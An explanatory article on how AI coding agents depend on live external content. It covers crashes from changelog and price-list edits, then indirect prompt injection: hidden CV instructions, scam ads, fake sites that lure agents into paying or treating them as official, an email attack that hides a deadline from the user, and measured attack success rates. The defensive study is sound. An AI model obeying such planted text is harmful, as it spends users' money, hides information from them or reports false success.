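# Runtime dependencies on mutable external content as a hazard for AI agents

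## Live external content and what it means to depend on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out actions through tools. It searches files, runs commands, opens web pages and sends requests to other services. Much of what an agent reads while it works lies outside the program, and other people can change it after the developers have tested and released the agent. Such a change can break or redirect the agent even though nobody has touched its code or model. Part of this problem is older than agents, because programs have long fetched settings and data over networks, but an agent may also act on ordinary prose.

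### Agents and their context

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a convenient example because the company documents it in detail. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a model that reasons, tools that act, and a surrounding program (the "harness") that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. Anthropic tells developers who build on the same machinery that the model evaluates the request, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats until the task is complete. To fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. Each result feeds into the next decision, so the text a tool returns can shape what the agent does next.

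The context is all the text the model can see at one moment. In Claude Code, it holds the conversation, file contents, command output, project instructions, notes saved from earlier sessions, and system instructions. Anthropic's *Context window* lists project instructions, saved notes, the names of outside tools, and short descriptions of "skills" among the text loaded before the user types anything. Skills are packaged instructions that load in full only when the agent uses them. When a long session fills the context, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary and rereads up to five of the files it had worked with. The same file can therefore enter one session twice, with different contents if it has changed in between.

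Ordinary code reads text through a parser, a routine that expects a fixed format. A parser for a price list extracts a number from a named field, and the program uses that number only as its programmers specified. A stray sentence in the file either causes an error or has no effect. A language model has no such fixed format. It receives instructions, data and tool results as one body of text, and infers from wording and position which parts are requests and which are material to work on. Training improves that inference but does not enforce the distinction the way a parser enforces a format. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide for users of its coding agent Codex, gives a web page and a software library's README (its introductory file) as examples of content that can contain instructions from strangers.

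Parsers and models are sensitive to different changes. Renaming a field can break a parser, but a model can usually handle it. Adding a persuasive sentence has no effect on most parsers but may change what a model does.

### Definitions

A runtime dependency is something a program must obtain or read while starting or running, not when its developers build it. Mutable external content is content outside the program that someone can change without releasing a new version of the program. The hazard exists only when a runtime dependency is also mutable external content. This excludes a web page that no program reads, and it excludes a word list that ships inside the program, which the program reads while running but which stays the same until the next release.

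A release gives developers an occasion to test, a version number to put in a bug report, and an earlier state to return to. Content that changes between releases bypasses all of that, and vendors often want it to. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes agent, hosts its list of recommended models online so that maintainers can update it without shipping a new version (*Model Catalog*). On a smaller scale, Claude Code shows at most three feedback cards per session by default, and Anthropic can change that limit from its servers without a release (*Tools reference*).

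Despite the word "must" in the definition, an agent can depend on live content even if it can start without it. Hermes, for example, falls back on a known good copy when the online list is unreachable, but it still counts as dependent because its behaviour follows the live version whenever that version is available.

### Three questions for sorting cases

Whether content can change after testing depends on when the program reads it. If developers copy a list into the program at build time, the list is fixed, and their tests cover the same copy that users will get. Content loaded at startup can change between launches. Content that an agent reads during a task can change between steps, and nobody can list it all in advance because the task determines which pages and files the agent opens.

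Either a parser or the model may read live external content. Tool descriptions go through both, with a parser handling the structured envelope and the model reading the sentences inside.

If the agent's maker controls the external content, it can test a change against its own agent before publishing it. A supplier, such as a model provider or the operator of a tool server, has other customers and its own schedule, and may not know that a particular agent reads its file. Some content, such as a public forum, can be changed by anyone, including people who want the agent to misbehave.

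An agent is most exposed when its model reads text mid-task from a page that anyone can edit. Remote switches controlled by the agent's maker can also cause harm, because one mistaken edit can reach every installation that fetches them.

### What a coding agent reads in one session

A Claude Code session begins by fetching feature flags, which are remote switches that turn parts of a program on or off. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, the features that depend on them include remote control of a session, a newer version of the component that connects to outside tools, and starting in "auto" mode by default on several subscription plans. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews most of the agent's actions, so a fetched flag helps determine how much the agent does without a person's approval. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records a setting, added on November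 6, that lets users stop the fetch and leave every flag at its built-in default. Flags are common in this kind of software. Cline, another coding agent, checks them on its maker's servers even when the user has turned off usage reporting.

Organisations on Team and Enterprise plans can add their own settings, which Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's servers. Since October 31, 2026, these settings have applied without an approval prompt, though Claude Code rejects a stored copy that fails verification.

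The open-source coding agent OpenCode builds its model list from an online catalogue, entries from model providers and the user's own configuration, as OpenCode's *Models* explains. If the user's configured default is unavailable, the program picks the newest supported model that is available. OpenCode Network Guide's *OpenCode Network Connections* (2026), based on a volunteer's reading of the version 1.3.0 source code, reports that OpenCode contacts the catalogue at startup and refreshes it hourly. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many model providers and tracks their cost, reads its list of prices and context sizes from the main branch of a public code repository. It does so at startup and on every reload, according to LiteLLM's *Model missing after Reload Price Data*.

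Claude Code connects to outside services through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers. By default, only the tools' names and the servers' general instructions load into the context at first. Whoever runs the server controls the wording of a tool's full definition, which loads when the model needs it.

The agent loads documentation and other web pages last, when the task calls for them. A search returns only titles and addresses, and a separate tool then fetches the page. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code first sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist, and caches the result for five minutes. This means that one of the agent's protections is itself live content. After fetching the page, the tool converts it to plain text. For most fetches, a small, fast model then reads the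 text and passes an answer to the main model, which doesn't receive the original page. The tool caches each response for 15 minutes by default. In modes where the agent would normally ask the user before fetching, it fetches from a built-in set of documentation sites without asking.

By default, OpenAI's Codex searches a stored index of web results instead of live pages. The company says this reduces exposure to hostile text, but it still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Using an index affects when a stranger's edit reaches the agent, but the agent still reads text written by strangers.

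| Content | When the program reads it | What reads it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flags (Claude Code) | During a session, sometimes taking effect in the next | Parser | Maker |
| Model catalogue (OpenCode) | Startup, then hourly | Parser | Catalogue's maintainers |
| Price and context-size list (LiteLLM) | Startup and each reload | Parser | Maker |
| MCP tool names and server instructions | Before the first request | Parser, then model | Server's operator |
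| Full MCP tool definitions | When the model needs the tool | Parser, then model | Server's operator |
| Blocklist of websites (Claude Code) | Before a page fetch | Parser | Maker |
| Documentation and web pages | During the task | Usually a small model, then the main one | Site's owner, or anyone where the page takes contributions |

### Hard cases

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version, usually with a fingerprint, a short value computed from the content that changes when the content changes. A pinned file can still contain a live link. In version 1 of OpenCode, a project's configuration file may name a web address from which the program loads instructions for the model. OpenCode's *Rules* specifies a five-second timeout for the fetch and says the program combines the fetched text with the project's other instructions. The sample address in the documentation points to a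 repository's main branch, which changes with every edit. The configuration file can therefore match its fingerprint for a year while the instructions at the address change every week. Under the definition, the page is mutable external content and the file is not, so the page is what needs scrutiny.

Whether the file creates a live dependency also depends on the program that reads it. In July 2026, OpenCode warned that version 2 kept the setting but did not yet load anything from it, so the same file created a live dependency only under the earlier version.

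A program that reads a local cache still depends on live external content if someone can change what the cache contains without a software release. When a Hermes user has never chosen a model, the program reads the default from a file on the user's disk and makes no network request at that moment. But while Hermes runs as a background gateway, it refreshes that file from an online list every 20 minutes, and maintainers can use the list to change the default for everyone who never picked a model. Hermes's bundled snapshot is on the same disk but is not mutable in this sense, because changing it requires a release.

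Caches also delay the effect of a change. After a fresh install or an upgrade, Claude Code may fetch its flags during one session and apply them in the next, so a user can easily look for the cause in the wrong session. Running copies of LiteLLM may hold different versions of the price list. The list has no date or revision mark, so LiteLLM tells its support staff to compare the number of entries, which would not reveal a changed price in an existing entry.

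The third hard case is a model whose name stays the same while the version behind it changes. Claude Code accepts short names such as "opus". Anthropic's *Model configuration* warns that each points to a recommended version, which changes over time. In November 2026, "opus" meant Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, offers similar "latest" names. The version they point to can change at any time, and OpenRouter's *Latest resolution* notes that users cannot use the name to roll back to an earlier one. The entry that links a name to a version is mutable external content because the supplier can edit it.

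A full model name is more stable than a moving one. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and configuration stay constant under one identifier. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. These are changes to someone else's running service rather than to content, so they fall outside the definition, though a user who sees different answers may not be able to tell which kind of change caused them. Software can also replace an exact name that the user has chosen. From version 2.1.257, Claude Code replaced "claude-fable-5" with the moving name "fable" in the personal settings of users who connect directly to Anthropic. It showed a notice once and did not change project or organisation settings.

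### Outages and compromised packages

In an ordinary outage, the content fails to arrive and the program has an error it can respond to. Hermes silently falls back to its cache or its bundled list, and LiteLLM keeps the previous price list when a reload fails. A changed file is harder to catch because the request succeeds. According to LiteLLM, a successful reload proves that the fetch worked "and nothing else". Hermes also checks the list's format and treats a list that fails as if it were unreachable, but a correctly formatted list with a bad entry passes.

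Outages can also change the content an agent receives. Before version 2.1.212 of Claude Code, if the service that extracts answers from web pages was overloaded, its error message could reach the model as though it were the page's text.

A compromised software package is third-party code to which an attacker has added something harmful. It normally has to be installed or updated, and then run, before it can do damage, and developers have version numbers and package scanners to help them control that process. Live text needs no installation and may contain nothing a scanner would recognise as code, and its effect depends on the reader. Most changes to live text are also honest, which is seldom true of a compromised package.

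Some cases are hard to classify. An agent may install a package in the middle of a task and read its README at the same time, taking in code and prose from the same author. OpenCode's experimental browser interface loads its own code from the vendor's servers. OpenCode Network Guide records one user's complaint that this code could change between releases and no longer match the installed program. The code fits the definition of mutable external content, even though no data parser or model reads it. Automatic updates fall outside the definition because they replace the program with a new release.

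### Breaking and steering

Changed content can do harm in two ways, by breaking an agent or by steering it. An agent breaks when all or part of it stops working, or works wrongly, because the content no longer matches what the code was written to handle. The failure can be obvious, as when a program fails to start, or easy to miss, as when LiteLLM records zero spending for a model missing from its price list. An agent is steered when it keeps working but the new text leads it to choose different actions. The hostile form is indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the content it reads as an instruction, though the user never gave it. Steering is not always hostile. If a library's maintainers rewrite their installation guide, an agent that follows it will run different commands the next day, which is usually what its user wants.

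Content read by a parser mostly risks breaking an agent, and content read by a model mostly risks steering it, but there are exceptions to both. A feature flag that only a parser reads can change whether a session starts with a person or a classifier reviewing actions. Text meant for the model can break the agent by being too long. If one file or tool result refills the context immediately after each summary, Claude Code stops summarising after a few attempts and shows an error. The user can see that failure, but a steered agent may finish its task and report success.

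## How a changed file can break a tool with no attacker involved

On January 7, 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.0 of Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, and many people who tried to start the program got the error "Invalid Version: 2.1.0 (2026-01-07)". The cause was a date added to a heading in the changelog, the file that lists what is new in each version. The edit stopped Claude Code from starting even on machines that had not installed the new version.

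### The Claude Code failure step by step

Anthropic keeps the changelog in a public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The changelog is a Markdown file, plain text with light formatting for human readers, and has a heading for each version. Claude Code downloads the file, saves a copy on the user's disk and uses it to show release notes. It finds the recent notes by treating the headings as version numbers and sorting them.

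The program did the sorting with a software library that compares version numbers in the semver format, which is three numbers separated by dots, with a few permitted additions. "2.0.76" fits the format, but "2.1.0 (2026-01-07)" does not, although a person could read it easily. The library raised an error that Claude Code had no code to handle. Because the sorting happened during startup, the error stopped the whole program.

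Older installations failed too, because they fetched the same file. In *Claude Code CLI was broken*, a discussion started by the user sneilan1 on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one participant explained that publishing the changelog had broken every version at once, and that the new version was not itself faulty. Someone still running 2.0.76 could therefore get an error about 2.1.0, which they had never installed. Going back to an earlier version, the usual response to a bad release, could not help while that version read the same heading. The same participant noted that a startup test might well have passed before publication, since it would have downloaded the old changelog.

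Users filed fifteen bug reports in two hours and shared workarounds. Some replaced the saved changelog with a nearly empty file and locked it so the program could not overwrite it. Others changed the program to extract the plain version number from each heading before comparing.

About two hours into the failure, Anthropic removed the date from the online changelog. The fix reached installed copies as easily as the mistake had, and they could start again without an update. Anthropic did not change the program, so it was still just as likely to crash on the next odd heading. Participants in sneilan1's discussion complained that the fix came with the message "Update CHANGELOG.md" and a blank description.

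### Where the accounts differ

The accounts agree on the cause, but they are less reliable on the timing, the number of versions that failed, and what Anthropic did besides editing the file.

Anthropic's changelog dates versions 2.0.75, 2.0.76 and 2.1.0 to January 7. A participant in sneilan1's discussion said that a single edit added entries for three versions and that only the newest heading had a date. The shared date may therefore be when the entries appeared, not when each version shipped. The edit came from an automation account, and participants disagreed about whether a script, a person or a language model had written it. None of them had seen Anthropic's release process.

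The claim that "all versions" failed also comes from a participant. Nobody seems to have published a list of versions tested, and at least one person in the discussion reported no trouble. Anyone who did not start a session during those two hours would have missed the failure. Some users may also have switched the download off. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Changelog* (2025) repeats a note from October 2025 that an existing Claude Code setting now also stopped the program from fetching release notes. Users could therefore have avoided the dependency three months before it caused harm, though few would have guessed that release notes could affect whether the program starts.

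The evidence that Anthropic returned to the previous version is the weakest. AI Insight Log's *Claude Code 2.1.1 Recovers After Changelog Crash with Hot‑Reloaded Skills*, a second-hand summary, reports that Anthropic rolled the program back to 2.0.76 and then restored service with version 2.1.1. It gets some details wrong, such as attributing automatic reloading of skills and other features to 2.1.1 when Anthropic lists them under 2.1.0. Anthropic's changelog also skips from 2.1.0 to 2.1.2, which is dated January 9. That gap proves little, because the changelog skips other numbers too, and Anthropic may have withdrawn 2.1.0 while it looked for the cause. But if 2.0.76 was reading the same broken heading, returning to it could not have ended the crash. The edit to the changelog explains the recovery without a rollback.

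Anthropic does not appear to have published an explanation. AI Insight Log cites a social media post by someone it calls a maintainer, which is not the same as a statement from the company. Anthropic posted an incident notice that day, but on another subject. IsDown's copy of the notice, *Claude subscription usage limits not visible in Claude.ai and Claude Code* (2026), lists the incident as minor and lasting about ten hours. Several people on Hacker News mentioned odd behaviour in their usage limits that day, but nothing connects this to the changelog.

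Anthropic handled a later crash more openly. In April 2026, Claude Code version 2.1.120 crashed when users resumed earlier sessions. In a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Claude Code v2.1.120 Crashes on Startup* (2026), Anthropic identified the faulty version and promised that automatic updates would move users back to 2.1.119. Because the fault was in the program itself, going back to an older version fixed it.

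It is unclear whether Anthropic has since made Claude Code more tolerant of odd headings. The changelog entries for versions 2.1.2 to 2.1.47, which run to February 18, 2026, list no such fix, but companies do not list every fix they make. According to Anthropic's network documentation, Claude Code still fetches a changelog feed from GitHub for the release notes it shows after an update and on request.

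### A stray bracket in LiteLLM's price list

On January 27, twenty days after the Claude Code failure, a typing error got into the price list that LiteLLM reads from GitHub. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) shows why this similar mistake did far less damage.

LiteLLM fetches the list when another program imports the library. An outside contributor's change had added an extra opening bracket to the list, which made the whole JSON file unreadable to a parser. LiteLLM caught the error and switched to a copy of the list bundled in its package. Maintainers found and reversed the change about 20 minutes later.

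No requests to models failed, because LiteLLM does not need the list to forward a request. It looks up the price only after it receives the model's answer, and the lookup runs inside code that catches any error, so the user still gets the answer if the lookup fails.

The damage depended on how old a user's package was. The bundled copy was only as recent as the release it came with, so people on older versions had no prices for newer models, such as GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's Azure service. They could still use those models, but LiteLLM recorded their spending on them as zero. LiteLLM had logged nothing when it switched to the bundled copy, and the first sign of trouble was users reporting the message "This model isn't mapped yet".

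LiteLLM rated the incident as low in severity. That seems fair for users who only wanted answers from a model, but a little too low for organisations that use LiteLLM to track their budgets. A zero looks like a real figure, so it is harder to notice in a monthly total than a blank or an error. The company does not estimate how much spending went unrecorded. The effects may also have lasted longer than the 20 minutes the broken file was online, because a program that started during that window would have kept the bundled prices until it next loaded the list.

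Afterwards, LiteLLM added an automatic check of the file's format before changes go live, and a log warning whenever the program falls back to its bundled copy. It also added a test that the bundled copy exists and contains common models. That test is easy to overlook because a missing copy causes no trouble until the program has to use it.

### A correct update that blocked new models

On February 23, LiteLLM had a longer and more serious failure, even though the price list contained no mistakes. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) trace the failure in *Incident Report* to information the running program held in two places.

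LiteLLM kept a price list and, for each provider, a collection of model names built from that list. It used the collections to work out which company a model belonged to. It built them once, at import. When the program later reloaded the price list, it replaced the prices but did not update the collections.

The difference mattered because LiteLLM uses a model's provider to check permissions. An administrator can let a user or team call every model from one provider with a single rule, such as "anthropic/*". When a request arrives, LiteLLM looks up the model's provider and compares it with the rule. Maintainers had just added Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the online list, and an administrator had reloaded the list. LiteLLM now had a price for the model, but the model's name was missing from the collection for Anthropic. LiteLLM could not identify the model's provider, so the rule did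 not match and every request for the model was refused.

The error message made this hard to diagnose. According to it, the user's key could access only "anthropic/*" models, and the user had tried to use "claude-sonnet-4-6", which is an Anthropic model. The administrator reloaded the list again and got the same result. Finding the cause and deploying a fix took about three hours. The automatic reload had the same flaw as the manual one, and the bug could also affect rules for OpenAI's and Google's models. LiteLLM now rebuilds the collections from the newly fetched list after each reload.

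Restarting the program would also have rebuilt the collections, because they are built at import. Two installations with the same version of LiteLLM and the same price list could therefore behave differently, depending on whether each had restarted since the list changed. Programs that refresh content while they run can have this problem.

Models that had worked before February 23 kept working. The problem affected only users who relied on a provider-wide rule. They could not use a new model at all, so Kankute and colleagues rate the severity for them as high.

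In January, LiteLLM lacked an entry for a model and let the request through, recording its cost as zero. In February, it lacked an entry in a different place and rejected the request. Both responses make sense, because an accountant can correct a missing price later, but a permission check that accepted every unrecognised name would give little protection. The harm from a stale or missing entry therefore depends on which part of the program uses it, and the person editing the list may not know which parts do.

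### OpenCode's model catalogue

OpenCode's online model catalogue could cause problems even without a bad edit. People behind corporate proxies, the servers through which some companies route all outside traffic, reported problems after moving to version 1 of the program. At startup, OpenCode requested the catalogue even when it already had a saved copy, and it did not use the proxy settings on the user's machine, so the company's network blocked the request or let it time out. One user said that version 0.15.31 had worked without trouble.

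OpenCode could have worked without the network, because it had both the saved copy and a list built into the program. The user asked for a setting to turn the fetch off. Until one existed, the only fix was for the company's network administrators to allow the catalogue's address, and some administrators would not.

The other reported failure came from the saved copy of the catalogue. While OpenCode runs, it writes updated versions to the user's disk. If the user closes the terminal or the machine goes to sleep during a write, the file may be left incomplete. One Windows user of version 1.15.13 found that OpenCode then failed at the next launch because it could not parse the incomplete file. The screen showed an "unexpected server error", and the parsing problem appeared only in the log.

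The program could have discarded the file and downloaded another, as the user suggested. The user also suggested writing each update to a temporary file and replacing the saved copy only once the update was complete. The earlier version 1 code ignored a saved copy it could not parse and turned to another source. OpenCode seems to have lost that fallback between the two versions.

These reports from individual users do not show how many people had the same experience. The diagnosis of the damaged file is fairly convincing because it is based on the program's log and includes a way to reproduce the failure.

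### Crashing and falling back

| Incident | Needed for the program's main job? | Response to a problem with the content | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, changelog heading | No | None, so the program stopped | An error about a version number |
| LiteLLM, stray bracket | No | Switched to the bundled list | Zero costs and "isn't mapped" messages for some newer models |
| LiteLLM, stale model names | Yes, to check permissions for new models | None, because the new list was valid | Refused requests |
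| OpenCode, blocked network | No, if a saved or built-in list is available | Tried the network anyway | Trouble at startup |
| OpenCode, damaged saved copy | Yes, to list the available models | Passed the error on | An "unexpected server error" |

The least important content in the table, Claude Code's release notes, caused the widest failure. Nobody needs them to write code, but Claude Code could not start without reading them, because the code that sorted their headings ran during startup and nothing caught its errors. LiteLLM's price list has more practical value, but losing it did less damage. The purpose of outside content is therefore a poor guide to whether it is essential, and developers need to look at what else stops working if the program fails to read it.

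Validation, or checking that content has the expected form before using it, would have helped in some of these cases. LiteLLM's new format check should catch another stray bracket before the file goes live, but it would not have helped in February, when the new data was correct. Claude Code did validate the heading in a sense, since the version library correctly rejected it, but the program had no fallback, such as skipping that entry or showing no release notes that day.

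The two January incidents make a strong case for having a fallback that lets the program keep running. The crash made the whole tool unavailable for about two hours, while the fallback made some cost figures wrong. For release notes, prices or a list of models to choose from, continuing with old content is nearly always better than stopping.

One advantage of the crash was that everyone noticed it. A participant in sneilan1's discussion said that at least the breakage was "clear & obvious". LiteLLM's old fallback could have gone unnoticed for much longer than 20 minutes. On a network that always blocked GitHub, the program would have used its bundled prices indefinitely, with nothing in the log to show it. A silent fallback makes the failure gradual, because the bundled copy gets further out of date as new models appear.

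For some content, stopping is better than using a fallback. LiteLLM lists its other outside dependencies and what happens when each is unavailable. If it cannot obtain the public keys that it uses to verify users' sign-in tokens, authentication fails, with no fallback. Being stricter here than with prices makes sense because an old key could admit someone whose token the organisation no longer trusts, and an outage is easier to fix than an intrusion. If LiteLLM cannot get the list of models on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, it substitutes a fixed list.

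However a program responds, someone has to learn that the content caused the problem, and all these tools made that difficult. Claude Code's users saw an error about a version that some of them did not have. LiteLLM's users saw an error about an unmapped model in January and a confusing refusal in February, and OpenCode's user had to read the server log to learn that a file would not parse. None of the on-screen messages identified the file that the program had failed to read or keep up with. LiteLLM now logs a warning when the live price list fails to load, but operators will see it only if they read the log.

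## How outside text can steer an agent

In the failures described so far, a parser rejected a file or the program held outdated information. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile kind of steering, someone plants an instruction in text the model reads, and the model follows it even though the program may be running normally. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model gives the rogue instruction.

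David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A recruiter's system gives a model each candidate's CV to score. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has steered it without having access to the system.

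The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits the Greshake paper and an earlier one by Perez and Ribeiro with distinguishing direct from indirect injection.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

A model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers can put labels around a fetched page and train a model to give labelled text less authority. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence, so they reduce the chance that the model will follow instructions in the page but don't eliminate it.

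David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the value the visitor typed, so the database never interprets that value as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. David C calls them "inherently confusable" and compares them to a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

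Outside text often contains legitimate instructions, which makes the problem harder. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a request that AI agents not follow the commands it discusses. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, found a request in a vendor's technical documentation for AI readers to fetch an index file first. A model that refused every instruction in fetched text could not follow an installation guide, so it has to judge which instructions fit the user's request. An attacker can write text that seems to fit, and the judgement is harder still when the user has told the agent to obey a particular page.

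An injection does harm only if someone plants the text, an agent reads it, the model follows the instructions in it, and the agent has a tool that can carry them out. Surveys of the web count planted texts. Laboratory tests start with the model already reading one and measure how often it complies. Neither shows how often all four steps occur in real use.

### Who can write to each channel

A web page's owner can change it at any time, and many sites also let visitors post comments, reviews or job adverts. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for prompt injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections they found. Another 18% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers advertising jobs. Under 2% came from comments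 and similar posts, so moderating comments would remove very few of the injections.

In December 2025, Unit 42 first reported a scam advert for "military glasses" on a public web page. Hidden text on the page, aimed at AI systems that review adverts, presented the advert as already approved. Unit 42 knew of no working ad checker that such an attack had fooled. In response, its parent company pointed customers to its web-filtering products.

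Attackers can use search results to reach agents they know nothing about, because their page only has to rank well for something an agent will look up. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes a fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its makers packed the page with search terms and hid text asking models to treat it as the official site. Zscaler tested the page on 26 models, and none accepted the fake when they also had the real site to compare it with. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given the fake page alone. An agent that starts from a search may not have a trusted reference to check the page against.

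Strangers can usually open issues or propose changes on a public code repository, and anyone can create their own. Zscaler found ten GitHub repositories, all from one attacker, that linked to fake sites containing instructions for agents. A coding agent looking for a software tool could find one of these repositories and follow the link. Zscaler published a list of the repositories and sites so that others could block them.

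A stranger who knows a person's email address can put text in front of that person's agent by sending an email. A calendar invitation can do the same, because its sender writes the description. Dziemian and colleagues included an email case in a public contest they ran to test agents. In this case, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. This was a test, but their paper also cites several researchers who have demonstrated indirect injection against products in use.

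Anyone who can edit or submit a shared document can add text meant to steer an agent. Unit 42's list of earlier real cases includes CVs with hidden "hire me" lines and academic papers with hidden requests for favourable reviews. It describes such cases as mostly low in impact or anecdotal, but they are still a useful warning because the people responsible were applicants and academics, not professional criminals.

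A tool can return text written by people its operator doesn't know. For example, a shop may run its own order-lookup tool, but the results can include a review written by a customer. The contest's organisers placed attacks in fields like this, such as "message" and "review". Text in the tool's description, which the tool's operator controls, can also steer the agent.

### What researchers found on the web in 2026

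In the other campaign in Zscaler's July report, attackers tried to make agents spend money. They built a site that looked like documentation for a Python library and pushed it to the top of search results for the library's name. Hidden text and machine-readable page data presented a worthless $3 licence key as the solution to an error. The visible page offered the same key to human developers.

To test the trick, Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models tested paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. The site was real, and the test shows that some models will pay under permissive conditions. But Zscaler did not identify any real agent that had paid, so its description of the result as "measurable real-world impact" seems too strong.

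The payment evidence doesn't show whether the attack succeeded. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reported that none was for the small amount the site requested. Zscaler thinks the attackers may have used the wallet in earlier scams. The site also took card payments, which would not appear in the wallet, so an attack could still have succeeded. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, records "financial losses", but an AI system wrote that summary and Zscaler's report does not support the claim.

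Unit 42 had described similar sites four months earlier. One used hidden text to push agents to buy running shoes, another asked for a donation, and a third asked for $5,000. The running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the payment campaign it described. The two companies were therefore partly looking at the same operation, so their findings are not fully independent evidence of how common these scams are.

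Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now actively using indirect injection. Google reported less alarming findings in April 2026, after searching several editions of Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for common injection phrases, used Gemini to sort the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and efforts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading, which would break an agent rather than steer it. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google found little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers had published.

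The category Google labels malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so that could mean a handful of extra pages or thousands. It also has a reason to reassure readers, because it sells AI agents, and a reason to warn them, because it sells security services.

Khodayari and colleagues provide the counts that Google leaves out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Including results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 injections, some with more than one purpose. About 8,900 were meant to disrupt AI systems, often with requests for random numbers or other nonsense, about 4,100 to protect content from reuse, about 3,100 to expose bots, and only 13 to steal information. Because the team searched for known English phrases, the true numbers are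 probably higher.

The same study also shows how much these pages change. Of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, about a third had no injection in the archived copy. In January 2026, the researchers rechecked injections embedded in the body of pages and found that about a third had disappeared. Some sites may have shown the automated browser a different page, although the team rechecked such cases by hand. A developer who inspected one of these pages for an agent in the autumn could have reached a different conclusion by winter.

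These surveys cannot cover email, private documents or most social media, where an agent often has access to something worth stealing. They also miss sites that show an injection only to AI agents. Victims may not notice a successful attack, because the agent's final answer can look normal. The lack of confirmed losses in these reports is encouraging, but it is fairly weak evidence that none have occurred.

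### How often models comply

Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025, in 41 scenarios involving tools, coding or control of a computer screen. Participants saw each response and adjusted their next attempt. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

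The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, advantages that real attackers seldom have. The paper therefore treats the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Calling them an upper bound seems slightly too reassuring, because the rates average over participants of very different skill and a good attacker would beat the average.

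How often attacks succeed can depend as much on the setting as on the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests released with it in February 2026, gives separate results for different uses. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that attacks in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

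Those figures also show that some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 17.8% per attempt, that chance would pass 90% after 12 attempts, but the measured figure was still below 90% after 200. An average success rate doesn't show whether a few tasks fail easily while many others hardly ever fail.

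Later models have resisted attacks better in some tests. Digital Applied (2026) cites coding results from the June system card for Claude Fable 5. Adaptive attackers given 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable when browsing, and VentureBeat reported that test attacks hijacked the model's browser agent about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged.

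Accounts of Anthropic's progress against prompt injection conflict. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critique from the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both can be right, because Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, which would make it better than one and worse than the other.

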